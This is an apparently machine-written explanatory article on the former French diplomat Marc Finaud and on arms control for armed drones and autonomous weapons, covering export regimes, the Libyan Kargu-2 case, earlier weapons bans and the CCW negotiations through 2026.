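# Marc Finaud on autonomous weapons and arms control

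## Marc Finaud's career and the record of his views

Marc Finaud (born 1953) is a former French diplomat who taught and researched arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and now campaigns for nuclear disarmament. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, are at most a side subject in his work. But he has written on several subjects central to the debate about them, including armed drones, treaties that ban weapons on humanitarian grounds, and how states check one another's compliance. Whether any of this applies to autonomous weapons depends on what he wrote, when he wrote it and in what capacity.

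### Diplomat, 1977 to 2013

Finaud joined the French foreign ministry's Military Cooperation Division in 1977. *Marc Finaud*, a biographical page from the European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank, lists his next postings. He was vice-consul in Leningrad, spent three years in Paris working on the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (the East–West forum that later became the OSCE), served as chief of staff to the ministry's secretary-general, and then went to Warsaw as first secretary.

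From 1989 to 1993, Finaud was second counsellor in the French delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing body in Geneva where states negotiate disarmament treaties by consensus. Of his postings, this was the closest to weapons law. He covered nuclear and outer space questions as well as conventional and biological weapons, and he also sat in the French delegation to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. The Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, while he was there, but it has produced no treaty since its talks on a nuclear test ban ended in 1996. In 2018, according to the GCSP's list, *Marc Finaud's Publications*, he compared the Conference to Sleeping Beauty in one editorial and asked in another article whether Geneva could become the city of disarmament again.

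From 1993 to 1996 he headed the ministry's information department and was its alternate spokesman, and towards the end of that period he also lectured on arms control at the University of Marne-la-Vallée. He then became deputy head of mission in Tel Aviv, where he joined the negotiating team of the EU's special envoy to the Middle East. In 2001 he moved to Sydney as consul-general. His years in Israel influenced his writing, including a 2015 book chapter that presents the 1996 ceasefire understanding between Israel and Lebanon, with its monitoring group, as a model of successful negotiation. While still a diplomat, he also published on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict under the pseudonym Marek Arnaud, first in an Australian journal in 2003 and then in a 2006 book. His signed articles attacking French nuclear policy begin only after he left the ministry in 2013, so they may not show when he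 first held those views.

### The GCSP, and whom he taught there

The GCSP is an international foundation that Switzerland set up in 1995 to train people who work on security policy. France seconded Finaud to it in 2004. According to the GCSP's profile page, *Mr Marc Finaud*, the secondment lasted until his 36-year diplomatic career ended in 2013, and he then worked at the centre until 2022. He trained diplomats and military officers in arms control, international security and human security (which puts the safety of people before that of states), and researched the same fields. Between 2013 and 2015 he was also a senior resident fellow in the weapons of mass destruction programme at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

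He led the GCSP's activities on arms proliferation under his former title, Head of Arms Proliferation. The centre now describes him as a Senior Advisor and Associate Fellow in its Global Fellowship Initiative, so he remains affiliated with it but does not hold a staff post.

There is more evidence of whom he taught than of how he taught them. His publication list includes a 2013 article on the international training of defence attachés, a 2019 piece on the skills diplomats need, and an English–French dictionary of security acronyms with more than 10,000 entries. In 2019, he and Micheline Calmy-Rey, a former president of Switzerland, published a paper titled "The North Korea Nuclear Deal: Our Students Did It", which suggests a negotiation exercise in class.

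Two public events show his approach more clearly. At Geneva Peace Week in 2020, the GCSP held a session called "Towards Evidence-based Arms Control and Disarmament" with the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva research centre that collects data on weapons and armed violence, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments. Many treaties need legislators' votes before a state can ratify them, and Finaud had published a GCSP paper on the role of parliaments in arms control in 2011.

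The other event took place in Basel on 12 and 13 April 2019, where legislators, financial experts and activists discussed how to move money out of nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. A notice on the GCSP's website, *GCSP's Marc Finaud, contributes to conference of Basel Peace Office* (2019), summarises his part. He replied to the arguments that nuclear-armed states use to justify their reliance on the weapons. He called for new talks between the United States and Russia, taking weapons off high alert, a policy of never using them first, and a freeze on modernisation. If the nuclear-armed states and their allies made no step-by-step progress, he concluded, states without the weapons had a responsibility to go ahead through initiatives such as the 2017 treaty that bans them. His format of claim and reply is an advocate's, and presents the case for one side. He used it again in a 2024 booklet,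 written with four co-authors, that sets out twenty "lies" about nuclear weapons and how to answer them.

### His present roles in the disarmament movement

Finaud does most of his current work as vice president of Initiatives pour le désarmement nucléaire (IDN), a French association that former defence minister Paul Quilès founded in 2014. He described the group in *International Day against Nuclear Testing* (2025), remarks he gave in Geneva on 29 August. Its president is General Bernard Norlain, a former commander of French air defence, and its board consists of former diplomats, officers, scientists and other civil society figures. IDN wants a national debate on nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Finaud argued that the board's make-up disproves the official claim of a French consensus on the policy. It does show that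 some former military officers dissent, but a board of like-minded people cannot show how common that dissent is.

He gave the same remarks as president of the French section of Parliamentarians for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, an international network of legislators. He still held his IDN post after President Macron's speech on nuclear deterrence of 2 March 2026, when he signed an article for the news agency Pressenza as the group's vice president.

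### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

States have no agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapon. The working definition used by campaigners such as Human Rights Watch (2024) is a system that can select a target and apply lethal force by itself once activated. A remotely flown drone is different because a human operator chooses the target and decides on the strike. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, the difference is that an autonomous system can carry out targeting and attack without a human "in the loop".

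The same aircraft may fall on either side of that line. In 2021 a UN panel reported that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020. Axios noted in *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) that this would probably be the first known case of its kind. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* was more cautious. The drones could probably tell people from vehicles but probably could not set priorities among objectives or weigh legal principles, and their operators had programmed the mission, which is itself a form of human control. The evidence-based arms control promoted at the 2020 session would need a way to settle such cases.

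Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and opened for signature in 1981. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) gives the convention's full title, which refers to weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The convention is a framework, and its rules are in five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A sixth could cover autonomous weapons. The talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017, as Bruun explains in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The GGE decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The treaty has 128 parties, according to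 Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). In November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

Much of the argument is about human control, the human judgement and ability to intervene that many states want to require whenever a weapon uses force. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the GCSP called the need for such control a well-established norm but said there is no agreement on what the term means in practice. The submission can't be taken as Finaud's position. The experts whom the GCSP credits include Federico Mantellassi, Jean-Marc Rickli and Simon Cleobury, its head of arms control and disarmament. The centre first spoke in the GGE on 5 March 2024 (GCSP, 2024), and Finaud had left the staff by then.

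### What he has published

Finaud's list of his own writings has about two hundred entries, counting translations separately, followed by interviews, press citations and videos up to March 2025. Nuclear weapons, Iran and the Middle East are the main subjects throughout. None of his own titles mentions autonomous weapons or artificial intelligence. The word "autonomy" appears repeatedly, but it refers to the self-government of territories. A 2010 GCSP paper is about whether autonomy can fulfil the right to self-determination, and several later texts concern Western Sahara.

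His research papers are the most solid part of the record. They include long studies in the GCSP's Geneva Papers series, such as a 2016 appraisal of the Iran nuclear deal and a 2020 paper on controlling the spread of armed drones, which is his own work closest to the subject of autonomous weapons. He has also followed the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for international transfers of conventional arms, from before its adoption in 2013 to a review of its first decade in 2023. In a 2006 article in a French journal of international law, he argued that misuse of the notion of the "unlawful combatant" damages international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the conduct of war. Any autonomous weapon would have to comply with that law. The record contains less on new military technology: a chapter on hypersonic missiles in a 2021 volume that Norlain edited, a paper on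 security in the age of biotechnology, and a short 2006 text on information technology and terrorism.

In a smaller group of texts, Finaud argues from precedent. In a 2017 paper he asked whether humanitarian disarmament, the practice of banning weapons because of what they do to people, was a powerful new paradigm or a naive utopia. The next year he considered whether the same reasoning could apply to nuclear weapons. He therefore extends arguments from one class of weapon to another himself, but a reader who extends them to autonomous weapons is making a separate inference, which is only as strong as the similarity between the weapons.

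Most of the list is commentary. Finaud gives interviews to Swiss and French broadcasters, Arab television channels and, very often, Iranian news agencies, usually on the diplomatic event of the week. These pieces record what he thought at the time but seldom leave room for a developed argument. The list's only mention of killer robots is in this category, under interviews and citations. It is an article by Simon Petite, published in the Geneva newspaper *Le Temps* on 2 June 2021 under the headline "Des robots tueurs ont-ils fait leurs premières victimes en Libye ?" (have killer robots claimed their first victims in Libya?). The entry shows that a journalist consulted him, or his work, on the Libyan case, but not what his opinion was. Within a week a Dutch-language article on the use of military drones by EU states had also cited him, and in March he had joined an hour-long debate about the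 war of the future on a Paris student radio station. All three came within a year of the drone paper, which may well be why people asked him.

Finaud's writing since the list ends is about nuclear weapons. The 2025 remarks deal with the victims of nuclear testing. In the 2026 article on Macron's speech, he discusses a new technology, manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, which he thinks encourage a first strike because they can evade defences, but he does not mention AI. His association, IDN, does so in its action plan of April 2026, which Pressenza published. IDN asks the nuclear powers to guarantee exclusive human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and to forbid delegating that decision to AI systems. The plan does not bear Finaud's signature, and it concerns the command of nuclear forces, a narrower question than the one before the GGE.

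## Armed drones and the gaps in export controls

Finaud studied the trade in armed drones with Cholpon Orozobekova of the Bulan Institute for Peace Innovations, a Geneva research organisation. In *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones* (Orozobekova and Finaud, 2020), they examined whether existing export rules can slow the spread of these aircraft. They concluded that the rules have little effect because most are voluntary and the largest sellers have stayed outside them. Orozobekova is the first author, and her master's thesis, *Proliferation of UAVs* (2019), has nearly the same title, so much of the research may be hers. However, Finaud's own publication list names no co-author for the paper.

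The two authors drew on government policies, states' reports on their arms sales, and studies by research institutes. They described how the United States, China and Israel export drones, then examined how far four international arrangements constrain those three countries. Autonomy is not their topic, and they mention artificial intelligence only once, when they describe the Songar, a Turkish drone armed with a machine gun or grenade launcher, as AI-controlled and able to fly in swarms.

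### Three exporters

Under President Obama, the United States sold armed drones sparingly. Buyers had to give assurances about how they would use the drones, and Congress often blocked sales. In October 2016, 53 states, including the United States, signed a joint declaration promising responsible exports and voluntary reporting. The Trump administration did not build on the declaration, and in April 2018 it loosened American export policy, partly to compete with China.

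The paper's most telling evidence concerns the buyers that the United States turned away. Jordan asked for American Predators, was refused, and bought two Chinese CH-4B drones that can fire missiles. Saudi Arabia also bought Chinese models, and China began setting up a production line there for up to 300 more. Congress refused to sell Reapers to Turkey, which later fielded its own armed drones, the Bayraktar TB2 and the Anka-S. Orozobekova and Finaud present the Turkish programme as a response to that refusal and date it to 2016, but the Anka first flew in 2010 and the TB2 in 2014. The American refusals may have delayed these countries or left them with less capable aircraft, but Orozobekova and Finaud did not try to measure that.

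According to the paper, China applies only two criteria to drone sales: the buyer must be a state, and states that want drones to fight terrorism get priority. Any government can therefore qualify. Before China's rise, Israel led the market, with 41 per cent of the world's drone exports between 2001 and 2011. However, that figure covers all drones, many of which were for surveillance. The paper shifts between armed and unarmed drones several times, which makes it hard to judge the size of the armed drone trade.

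### What the four regimes cover

The table gives the position of the three exporters when the paper appeared in August 2020.

| Regime | Legal force | How it covers armed drones | United States | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), 2013 | Binding on its parties | Through the UN register's descriptions | Signed in 2013, renounced its signature in 2019 | Joined in July 2020 | Signed in 2014, not ratified |
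| UN Register of Conventional Arms, 1991 | Voluntary | In a subcategory of their own since 2016 | Reports drone sales | Listed no armed drones for 2017 | Has never reported a drone transfer |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), 1987 | Voluntary | By range and payload | Member | Outside | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Voluntary | On both its control lists | Member | Outside | Outside |

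The ATT covers unmanned combat aircraft, although it does not mention drones. It applies to eight categories of weapon, including combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each party defines these categories itself, but its definitions cannot be narrower than the descriptions in the UN register, which explicitly include unmanned combat aircraft. Parties must assess each export and refuse it in certain cases, such as when the buyer is likely to use the weapons to violate human rights. China long objected to this test because it thought exporters could use it as a pretext.

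Parties must also report their arms exports and imports every year, but the share that do so fell from 79 per cent for 2015 to 71 per cent for 2016, 64 per cent for 2017 and 60 per cent for 2018. The treaty's secretariat has no mandate to analyse the reports, even to point out that a seller's figures contradict a buyer's, and there is no penalty for a false or missing report. Other states, campaigners and researchers can compare the figures themselves, which sometimes reveals discrepancies. For example, Slovakia declared that it had imported two armed drones from Israel in 2017, a sale that Israel had not reported to the UN register.

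The MTCR has 35 members, who apply common guidelines through their own export laws. Its founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and the regime still classifies drones by the same criteria as missiles. Orozobekova and Finaud credit it with some success while the main exporters were members, since most members refrained from selling drones to non-members. That success faded as China and Israel gained market share. China applied to join in 2004, but the members rejected it over Chinese firms' dealings with missile programmes in countries such as North Korea.

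The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement exchange information every six months on the conventional arms they deliver to non-members. They have also agreed to control equipment that can turn a crewed aircraft into a drone. But they have never agreed on which countries are "states of concern", and no rule requires any of them to refuse a sale.

### Six recommendations

Orozobekova and Finaud end with six proposals:

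1. Persuade the main producers to join the ATT, partly through regional meetings that address their suspicions of it.
2. Revise the MTCR's guidelines and annex to cover the most lethal armed drones, and open the discussion to the 140 states that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, a broader agreement on ballistic missiles.
3. Align the memberships of the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement, then press China, Iran, Iraq, Israel and Pakistan to join or at least to follow the same guidelines.
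4. Have the exporting states, with the United States in the lead, convince others to set new norms on the spread of armed drones.
5. Bring China to the negotiating table so that it joins the ATT and the other regimes.
6. Use the 2016 joint declaration as the basis for international standards on the sale, transfer and later use of military drones, starting with a high-level meeting.

Most of the proposals concern membership. The paper treats the rules as broadly sound and the absence of key states as the main defect, and it reports that many experts think the ATT already contains everything needed to control armed drones. Article 36 (2020), a British organisation that works on weapons and civilian harm, drew a different conclusion from the joint declaration. It argued that if states worry about the "proliferation" of drones in particular, they must think the technology poses problems of its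 own, since otherwise the general rules for all weapons would be enough. On that view, wider membership would not be sufficient, and the second and sixth proposals, which concern the content of the rules, matter most.

### Range and payload, but not who selects the target

The MTCR's strictest category, Category I, covers drones that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. China's CH-5, which Orozobekova and Finaud describe, is well above both limits. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and dives into its target. In *Interdire l'usage des robots tueurs est devenu une urgence*, Delepierre (2021) gave the manufacturer's figures for it as a total weight of 7 kg, a top speed of 72 km/h and a flight time of 30 minutes. It could cover 36 km in a straight line at full speed, but in practice it must stay within 5 km of its operator, according to Theatrum Belli's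 *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*.

| | Category I threshold | CH-5 | Kargu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 300 km | 10,000 km | 36 km at most |
| Payload | 500 kg | 1,000 kg | Under 7 kg |
| Who selects the target | Not a criterion | Normally a remote operator | An operator or, in autonomous mode, the drone's software |

An official who applies the threshold will restrict the CH-5 but not the Kargu-2, even though the Kargu-2 is the one that may be able to choose its own target. The official will also treat a Kargu-2 the same whether it is under manual control or in autonomous mode, because changing the software doesn't change the drone's range or payload.

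This inference is based on the paper but does not appear in it. The paper's own objection to the threshold comes from the analyst P. Sartori, who argues that small drones make up as much as 80 per cent of the market and that even one of them could deliver kilograms of a biological agent. A lower threshold would meet Sartori's objection but would not address autonomy, because it would still be a limit on weight and distance.

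The other regimes cover the Kargu-2 unevenly. The UN register's 2016 subcategory describes fixed-wing aircraft that fire or drop weapons, but the Kargu-2 is a quadcopter that is itself the weapon, so it is doubtful whether the ATT covers it through that subcategory. The Wassenaar munitions list fits it better because it sets no minimum size for military drones. Turkey belongs to both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the MTCR, yet the Kargu-2 appeared in Libya, which had been under a UN arms embargo since 2011.

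### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and pushed back Khalifa Haftar's troops, who had been besieging the city. A year later, a UN panel of experts described the fighting in a report that Rešlová excerpts for teaching in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. According to the panel, combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator.

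The panel's wording does not establish that a robot had killed on its own initiative for the first time, though many newspapers read it that way. Delepierre wrote that the drone had targeted people without any order to do so. But the word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and a drone that can work without a data link may still have had one at the time. The panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. An article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints says the panel reported "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but in the panel's text the phrase refers to those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

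Experts disagreed about whether the drones had operated autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first to write about the passage, thought it "heavily implies" that they used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that it had, and he noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were in use in the same battle. Definitions of autonomous weapons also vary. Some include Israel's Harpy, which was developed in the 1980s, long before the Kargu-2, and which circles for hours and dives on any enemy radar it detects.

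Kallenborn's most important point for export controls was that autonomy is largely a matter of programming. He said a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target. Inspectors who recover the wreckage can identify the model and trace the manufacturer, but they may be unable to tell how the drone selected its last target unless its software or records survive.

The drone paper came out seven months before the panel's report, so it could not discuss the report and does not show what Finaud told *Le Temps* about the case. His publication list records only that the newspaper cited him.

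### What has changed since 2020

The first major change came a month before the paper appeared, when China joined the ATT on 6 July 2020. The paper notes this in an endnote, but its main text still calls China a non-signatory and urges it to join. China, one of the three exporters, is now legally bound to assess and report its drone sales. This is real progress on the fifth recommendation, but it also exposes a weakness in the paper's emphasis on membership, because China's reports will get no more official scrutiny than any other party's. The treaty now has more than 110 parties, but the United States and Israel are still not among them.

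American policy on the MTCR has moved in the opposite direction from what Orozobekova and Finaud wanted. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as part of the regime's less restricted category, which made it easier to export large, slow models such as the Reaper. Speed, like range and payload, does not show whether a person or the drone selects the target. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review sales of large drones as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft, rather than missiles.

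The war in Ukraine has changed the market. The paper's annex lists Ukraine as a producer with no exports and dates its first armed drone to 2017. Thierry reported in *« L'Europe est nue »* (2026) that Ukrainian companies came in large numbers to the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2026, with drones as their main attraction. Drones now account for 80 per cent of Russian losses in Ukraine, according to Clubic's *La France n'est pas prête pour la guerre des drones* (2026), an article on a French Senate report. On 13 April 2026, President Zelensky announced that his army had captured an enemy position using only robots and drones. De Roucy Rochegonde (2026) uses this episode to open an essay on the loss of human control in war.

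### When states build their own drones

Export controls restrict sellers, so they lose much of their force when a country can make the weapon at home. The paper's annex already suggested this problem. It classes 15 of its 20 states as producers of armed drones and only four (China, Iran, Israel and the United States) as exporters. Some of the 15, including France and Germany, had development programmes but no finished aircraft. The annex lists Turkey as a producer but not an exporter, which the UN panel's account of Turkish technology in Libya contradicts.

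Drone production has since spread beyond national industries. France's 152nd Infantry Regiment, which got its first drone in 2019, now builds its own, as Boero reported in *« Je vois tout »* (2026). UNIDIR described drones in *Armed and Dangerous* (2024) as a mainstay of both state and non-state arsenals. Armed groups can adapt commercial models, which arms export licences were never meant to cover, and governments have mostly responded by defending against drones rather than limiting access to them, according to a commentary in International Policy Digest.

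Export controls can still slow a national programme to build large drones that fly for thousands of kilometres, by restricting the engines, sensors and satellite links that few countries make well. The Wassenaar states' decision to control certain drone engines follows this logic. Controls are much less promising for small drones, and least promising for the software that would make them autonomous, because a government can write that software itself or copy it without anything crossing a border.

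Orozobekova and Finaud note in passing that international humanitarian law applies when a state uses an armed drone in a conflict, even if that state has not joined the Arms Trade Treaty. Unlike export controls, this law binds whoever uses the weapon, wherever it was made.

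## Earlier weapons bans as a model for autonomous weapons

A treaty that bans a weapon reaches further than export controls because it applies to every state that joins, whether that state buys the weapon, builds it or copies its software. Finaud has argued for bans on humanitarian grounds for years. In February 2017 he published *Humanitarian Disarmament: Powerful New Paradigm or Naive Utopia?* in the GCSP's Geneva Papers series. He also made the case in *A Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (2017), an editorial published three days after states adopted the nuclear ban, and in *Can the Humanitarian Paradigm Be Applied to Nuclear Weapons?* (2018), a paper for the Geneva Academy, a law institute.

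The editorial and the 2018 paper do not mention autonomous weapons, but Finaud discussed them in a GCSP podcast in the spring of 2021. He listed killer robots alongside cyber weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas, hypersonic weapons and space weapons, and said states had no consensus on new agreements for any of them. He added, without giving a reason, that autonomous weapons were "probably most likely to see a basic understanding or agreement".

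### Finaud's case for humanitarian disarmament

The bans Finaud describes followed much the same course, though he does not set out a procedure. Campaigners documented the harm, persuaded governments to discuss the safety of people as well as the balance of power, and found states willing to lead. Those states then adopted a treaty without the major powers.

The harm from landmines and cluster munitions was easy to document. Mines stay in the ground after a war, and cluster munitions scatter bomblets that often fail to explode and then act like mines. In the 2018 paper, Finaud wrote that civilians suffered most from such weapons, especially in internal conflicts. The evidence on nuclear weapons was partly a forecast. He cited studies projecting that a war with 100 warheads would cause a famine affecting a billion people; a year earlier he had put the figure for a limited war at two billion.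 Conferences in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit and Vienna in 2014 discussed the humanitarian consequences of a nuclear explosion.

The change in how governments talked about weapons began with landmines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines started in 1992, two years before a UN report popularised the term "human security". A course by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium presents the campaign as a practical demonstration of the idea. Finaud credits supporters of the nuclear ban with the same change. Early in the 2018 paper, he writes that the international community no longer addresses nuclear weapons in national security terms, but near the end he writes that it no longer does so "only" in those terms. The second version is more accurate because, as he reports, the nuclear-armed states still defend their arsenals on national security grounds.

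Campaigners can't adopt treaties, so they need what Finaud calls "champion states". Canada took that role for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, while Austria and Mexico were among the leaders on nuclear weapons. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2023), the coalition also includes survivors, who lobby from first-hand knowledge, and UN bodies, which circulate research and help with logistics.

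More than 120 states adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. Most nuclear-armed states and their allies had boycotted the preparatory meetings. Finaud expected the treaty to affect even states that did not join, though indirectly. He thought that once it was in force and had wide support, nuclear-armed states would find it harder to call their weapons legitimate, and it would put pressure on allies that host the weapons and banks that finance their makers. He thought it might enter into force in less than two years, but it took three and a half.

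*Humanitarian disarmament* (2020), a historical study, argues that none of this was new and traces humanitarian motives for disarmament to long before 1997. Finaud partly agrees, since his own account begins in the nineteenth century. His 2018 paper quotes the political scientist Denise Garcia, who coined the term "humanitarian security regimes" for treaties of this kind. Her discussion of these regimes included killer robots, but his did not.

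### Blinding lasers

The closest precedent for autonomous weapons is the 1995 CCW protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which the parties adopted before any army had used such lasers on a large scale.

| Weapon | Ban | Where states negotiated | Use before the ban | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | CCW, by consensus | Almost none | All joined |
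| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997 | Separate process led by Canada | Widespread | None joined |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | Separate process led by Norway | Widespread | None joined |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | Conference convened by the UN General Assembly | Two bombs in 1945, then over 2,000 tests | None joined |

The laser protocol is the only one of the four that all three powers accepted, and the only one that came early. Its timing may not explain their acceptance, however, because they also gave up very little. They saw little military use for a weapon that blinds soldiers, and the protocol let them keep lasers for range-finding and guidance.

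### How autonomous weapons differ

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines, looking at the issue, the actors and the institutions. They concluded that the campaign was unlikely to obtain a binding treaty through the CCW because it had modelled its strategy on earlier successes without adapting it to autonomous weapons. They recommended changing the choice of institution, the substance of the demands and the design of the rules.

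Autonomous weapons do differ from landmines in ways that matter for a ban. Landmines are objects that a treaty can define and inspectors can count and destroy, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that may leave no outward sign, as with the Kargu-2. Armies could also tolerate giving up mines, but autonomy is worth more to them because a drone that needs no link to its operator keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

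Evidence of harm is also weaker. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that armies are deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and that reports have linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. However, military AI includes software that recommends targets to a human officer, which is not an autonomous weapon under the campaign's definition. In the Libyan case, nobody has established that a drone selected its own targets.

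The treaty banning nuclear weapons partly answers this objection. Its supporters also faced a weapon its owners valued highly and relied on forecasts of harm, yet they got their treaty. But none of the owners has joined it. If the same happened with autonomous weapons, the leading developers would remain outside the ban.

Supporters of early action have a better answer. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats delegating a decision to kill as a moral line and quotes the UN Secretary-General to the same effect. If it is wrong for a machine to make that decision, it is wrong regardless of how many people the machine kills or whether it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Campaigners would not need to wait for a count of victims. The argument will not persuade a government that judges weapons by their results,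 and such a government may argue that a more accurate machine would spare civilians.

Timing also matters because armies have more to lose from a ban once they have bought a weapon, trained with it and built their plans around it. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in widespread use. States are therefore losing the chance to act as early as they did on blinding lasers.

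### The two-tier approach

Most treaty proposals no longer call for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Under the two-tier approach, states would prohibit those that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. The ICRC supported this approach in an October 2025 position paper, which called for prohibiting weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, including those whose effects are unpredictable, and strictly regulating the others. Such regulation could limit the targets a weapon may attack, the area it may search and the time it may operate, and require a person to supervise it and be able to switch it off.

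This avoids some problems with the landmine model. States could treat a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles differently from a drone that hunts people in a town, and the military powers would not have to give up autonomy altogether.

The main objection is that the first tier may add nothing, because a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already unlawful to use. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most CCW states wanted a new binding instrument, while a minority held that existing law was enough. Supporters of a treaty reply that it would clarify what the general rules require, so that each government no longer decides for itself how much unpredictability is acceptable. Since 2021, the ICRC has also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That proposal goes further, because it would forbid such a weapon even if its user could show that it obeyed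 the existing rules. Of the ICRC's proposals, this one most resembles the ban on blinding lasers.

The second tier depends on the meaning of human control, and the GCSP found no agreed meaning. Without one, states could accept the two-tier structure and still disagree about most of its content. The GCSP made its 2024 submission, which does not speak for Finaud, in response to a December 2023 General Assembly resolution. It was concerned about both the development of the weapons and how efforts to regulate them were going.

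### The CCW talks from 2014 to 2026

In 2019, five years into the talks, the CCW states endorsed eleven guiding principles. The first confirms that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Sauer wrote of "low ambitions and negligible outcomes" in *Stepping back from the brink*.

The first test of Finaud's optimistic forecast of spring 2021 was the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which ended that December without progress. These conferences take place about every five years. According to The Japan Times (2021), Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding rules. Of the five subjects on Finaud's list, explosive weapons in populated areas produced an agreement first. In Dublin in November 2022, more than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a political declaration on these weapons that is not legally binding.

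In 2023 the CCW states gave the GGE the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

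The GGE finished its mandate on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains the set of elements that the mandate required. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting for the next review conference that the report covered three years of intensive work. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

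Several proposals for such negotiations followed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Six days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

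The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, described how the proposal was weakened under the consensus rule. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, a "framework protocol" appeared, a term that hardly anyone could explain. During the night, the majority dropped the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases and they were removed by 3:30.

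So a state can use consensus to weaken a text without formally casting a veto. The GGE's mandate was ending, and if the conference had agreed on nothing, there might have been no further talks. The majority had more to fear from failure than Russia did, so it gave up its own wording to get agreement.

The states agreed to take two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, ABC News reported. The new wording is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But states left open whether the instrument will be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms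 producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Any of them can block the final text in 2028.

### Leaving the CCW or staying in it

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now act elsewhere. Cluster munitions are the best precedent for this. When the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway invited willing states to a separate process, and they had a treaty within two years. The major producers later sought a weaker protocol in the CCW but failed in 2011, according to a timeline by the Harvard Law School Human Rights Program (2022). Many of the opponents were parties to the new ban who feared that the protocol would make the weapons acceptable again, and because the CCW decides by consensus, they too could block it.

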